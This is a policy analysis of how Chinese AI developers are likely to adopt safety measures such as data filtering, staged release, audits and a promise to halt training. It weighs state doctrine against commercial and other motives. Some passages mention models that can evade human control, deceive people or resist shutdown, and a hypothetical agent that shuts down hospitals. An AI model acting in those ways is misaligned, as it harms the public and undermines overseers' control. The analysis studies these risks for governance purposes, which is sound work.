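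Removing papers on making pathogens more dangerous from training data would do little harm to most companies' growth, since few customers need a chatbot with that ability. A company that sells to drug developers would lose more, because some of those papers also help people design vaccines. It could offer vetted laboratories a separate model trained with the papers included.

Hacking ability is harder to remove because it draws on ordinary programming skill, and Moonshot's filtered model kept most of its score on the company's hacking test. Filtering also makes models less useful to defenders. Moonshot argued that open models help organisations inspect old software that gets little attention. Zhipu, which advertises its models' skill at finding flaws, chose to train for hacking rather than filter it out.

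The random sample of 4,000 items that filing requires is too small to check the filter. If one document in a million contained dangerous biological information, the sample would have only about a 0.4 percent chance of including one. Two new methods would work better, and CAICT could use either if it hired biologists. An inspector could plant known dangerous documents in the data and see whether the filter catches them, or test the finished model.

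TC260's advice includes filtering training data, and officials could build on the inspection of training data they use for filing. Filtering also suits China's preference for open models, because its effects remain in the weights when they are released. These are good reasons to expect developers to filter biology and chemistry data. Companies have commercial reasons both for and against filtering hacking data, and the draft export controls may not determine which they choose.

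### A unilateral promise to halt training

A developer making this kind of promise might commit to stop training a model if it shows that it can evade human control and the developer can't correct it, whatever competitors do. The last clause makes the promise unilateral and causes most of the difficulty.

TC260 names the danger but asks companies only to watch for it, and does not specify when the risk would become intolerable.

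Suppose Zhipu makes the promise and keeps it by stopping for six months. If it was about half a year behind the best American models, it ends up about a year behind and loses some customers to DeepSeek and Moonshot. Under the doctrine, China is then less secure because one of its leading companies has fallen further behind. The pause also gives China little protection, since another company may build the same kind of model in the meantime. An official could still defend the pause if Zhipu's model seemed likely to do serious damage inside China, but would need strong evidence from an unreleased model.

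Inspectors would also find it hard to confirm that training had stopped, because a company can use the same chips to serve customers. Chinese regulators have no authority over data centres in other countries, and Alvin Wang Graylin, another contributor to Asia Society's account, reports that Chinese companies still train frontier models largely on advanced Nvidia-class hardware they access through offshore partners.

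Nor does any binding Chinese rule provide for such a halt, and the Shanghai framework, which does, is voluntary.

Individual scientists have more freedom than companies to support a pause. Zeng Yi signed the 2023 open letter calling for a pause in giant AI experiments, according to MIRI. Companies are more likely to make weaker commitments. DeepSeek's policy ruled out releasing a model with unacceptable remaining risk but did not restrict training. A halt that American companies had to match would answer the objection about falling behind, but compliance would be no easier to verify.

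If no Chinese company promises to halt, that will be poor evidence that state doctrine was the reason, since American companies have retreated from similar promises without such a doctrine.

### How China received the calls to slow down

In September 2026, Dario Amodei wrote that pacing AI worldwide would require cooperation with China, which gave Chinese officials an occasion to discuss a shared slowdown. In the same essay, he called a Chinese lead in AI a grave danger and asked Washington to keep restricting sales of advanced chips and chipmaking equipment to China (Castillo and Chan, 2026, *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO’s call to curb China's AI development*). He also wanted a crackdown on chip smuggling and on remote access to data centres outside China (Stan, 2026, *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script*). To a Chinese developer, these proposals would have looked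 like a plan to slow down while losing the means to catch up.

Guo Jiakun of the Foreign Ministry repeated Xi's line about better safeguards and warned against "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition". The Commerce Ministry also criticised the essay, and state media called it a Cold War playbook. The legal scholar Wen Yuheng told CCTV News that the argument was one-sided because China's progress in AI was not necessarily connected to American national security.

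In an essay that month, Chen Yixin, the minister of state security, named six kinds of AI risk but did not ask for restraint, which the security services might have been expected to favour. Lee points out that Chen began with political security and warned that a convincing fake involving a senior leader could set off unrest. Chen proposed stronger Party leadership, tighter control of data and online information, better monitoring and more domestic technology. Lee concludes that the main Chinese debate is about control and speed, whereas the American one is about safety and speed. That fits Chen's essay well but TC260's latest framework less well, because the framework gives much more space to models that deceive people or resist shutdown.

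Some of the resentment predates Amodei's essay. In Geopolitechs' *Is Mythos Restarting U.S.-China AI Safety Dialogue?*, Chinese experts ask why the United States, which lacks even a basic federal framework for AI, keeps presenting itself as the leader on safety. Lim (2026), in *China is ready to address AI risks, just not on US terms*, argues that Beijing wants an equal role in setting international standards. But Concordia AI's *China-US launch AI dialogue* (2026) describes Chinese specialists as cautiously optimistic when the two governments announced their dialogue in May. It cites warnings that loss of control could cause nuclear, biological and financial crises, and that only China and the United States could lead an effective response.

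The September reaction is therefore weak evidence of how Beijing would respond to a proposal to slow down on equal terms, which Washington has not made. The Center for American Progress urged negotiators to discuss such a slowdown in *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026). Before the summit, however, Trump wrote that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is" and that this was also China's position. Lee reports that neither side agreed to slow anything down.

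### Chips, money and other explanations

Companies may choose their safety measures for reasons that have little to do with the doctrine. These reasons often lead to the same forecast as the doctrine, so the cases where the forecasts differ are the useful ones for judging the doctrine's influence.

A shortage of computing power could explain why developers test so little. *Chipping Away at Chinese AI Risks* (Uren, 2026) quotes two journalists who toured Chinese laboratories in May and heard complaints about the shortage from "basically every AI researcher". Several people told Graylin that companies short of chips are more likely to cut corners on safety. If this explanation is right, testing will expand once chips become plentiful, even if no official text changes. However, companies that want export controls lifted have a reason to make this claim, and Moonshot had enough computing power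 to compare its filtered model with an unfiltered one.

If revenue is the main motive, companies will protect what customers pay for, such as agents that resist hijacking, and neglect biological risks. They will also stop publishing their strongest models once they can sell access to them, perhaps giving safety as the reason. Judging by the four questions, we would instead expect short delays followed by open release. Graylin describes DeepSeek as partly state-owned and without a conventional business model, so it should have less commercial reason than Zhipu or Moonshot to work on safety. Yet it wrote the most detailed release policy of the three, though the policy soon disappeared from its website.

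Foreign customers could push for published thresholds and outside audits, which score poorly on the four questions. Graylin reports that Chinese laboratories earn a growing share of their revenue abroad, so these customers could have influence. So far they seem to want other things, as the House Homeland Security Committee found that cost, customisation and near-frontier performance were driving American adoption. If Zhipu published a framework soon after a large European bank demanded one, the bank's demand would be a better explanation than the doctrine.

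If Chinese developers imitate American companies, they should adopt the same measures in roughly the same order, a few months later. Four months after Anthropic restricted Mythos Preview, Zhipu delayed the release of GLM-5.3's weights. *The Chinese lab getting serious about AI safety* (Inferential Gap, 2026) describes a billion-dollar bet by Zhipu on interpretability, a field in which Anthropic is prominent and which no binding Chinese rule requires. Imitation would also give Chinese companies no reason to adopt promises that American ones are dropping. The two accounts differ most over audits. If American companies give outside evaluators more access, the imitation account predicts that Chinese companies will invite independent evaluators too, while the account based on the four questions predicts that they will go to CAICT or the Shanghai laboratory.

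If the talks with Washington are influencing developers, progress on shared terms for incidents, exchanges of testing methods and controls on criminals' access should come around summits and stop if the talks fail. Reporting to Chinese regulators would continue either way. ChinaFile's *Are There Any Good Ideas for AI Governance?* reports that Foreign Ministry officials, not technical experts, led the Chinese delegation in 2024. If CAICT's testers took a leading part in the next round, that would suggest the talks were starting to affect what developers do.

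Most of these explanations predict limits on agents and at least some data filtering, so neither measure would be strong evidence that the doctrine influences developers. Better evidence would be several companies adopting a costly measure soon after the state calls for it in an official text, if the measure wins no customers and has no American precedent. No measure against severe risks clearly meets these criteria yet.

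### What would overturn the forecasts

Beijing's position could still change. A specialist quoted in ChinaTalk's *Xi-Trump to talk AI Safety, Huh?* said that, before Mythos, the government was considering frontier safety but had not decided on its position. Uren expects regulators eventually to restrict very capable open models because some hacking done with them will embarrass the Party. Such restrictions would be a larger change than the automatic licences in the October draft suggest.

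| Measure | What would overturn the forecast |
|---|---|
| Content safeguards | Officials drop filing for most services to speed up growth |
| Agent limits and shutdown | Regulators relax the planned standards because agents spread too slowly |
| State-linked testing | CAICT's tests stay voluntary and developers with weak safeguards stay away |
| Incident reporting | Regulators punish the first companies that report, and others start hiding incidents |
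| Protection of weights | Companies publish their strongest models so quickly that they stop paying for protection |
| Staged release | A company gains many customers by publishing at once, or the state bans such releases altogether |
| Removal of dangerous knowledge | Filtered models do clearly worse at ordinary work, or retraining restores the knowledge cheaply |
| Published thresholds | A binding law requires them, or the state sets secret limits of its own |
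| Independent audit | Large foreign buyers refuse models without one |
| Promise to halt | The United States and China agree on a halt that both can verify |

A serious incident inside China would change several of these forecasts. If an AI agent shut down hospitals in a Chinese city, people asking for more tests would no longer have to prove that the danger was real, and the delay from testing would seem less harmful than another failure. The effects would depend largely on the kind of incident. The hospital shutdown would probably lead to stricter rules on agents and compulsory reporting, but might not change how biological risks are handled. An outbreak traced to an open model could end the open release of models with extensive knowledge of biology.

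A binding AI law would matter most if it regulated models based on their capabilities. The Nanjing draft mostly regulates uses, so a law that followed it might not require developers to publish thresholds. Whether they will do so is currently uncertain, but it would become very likely if a law required it.
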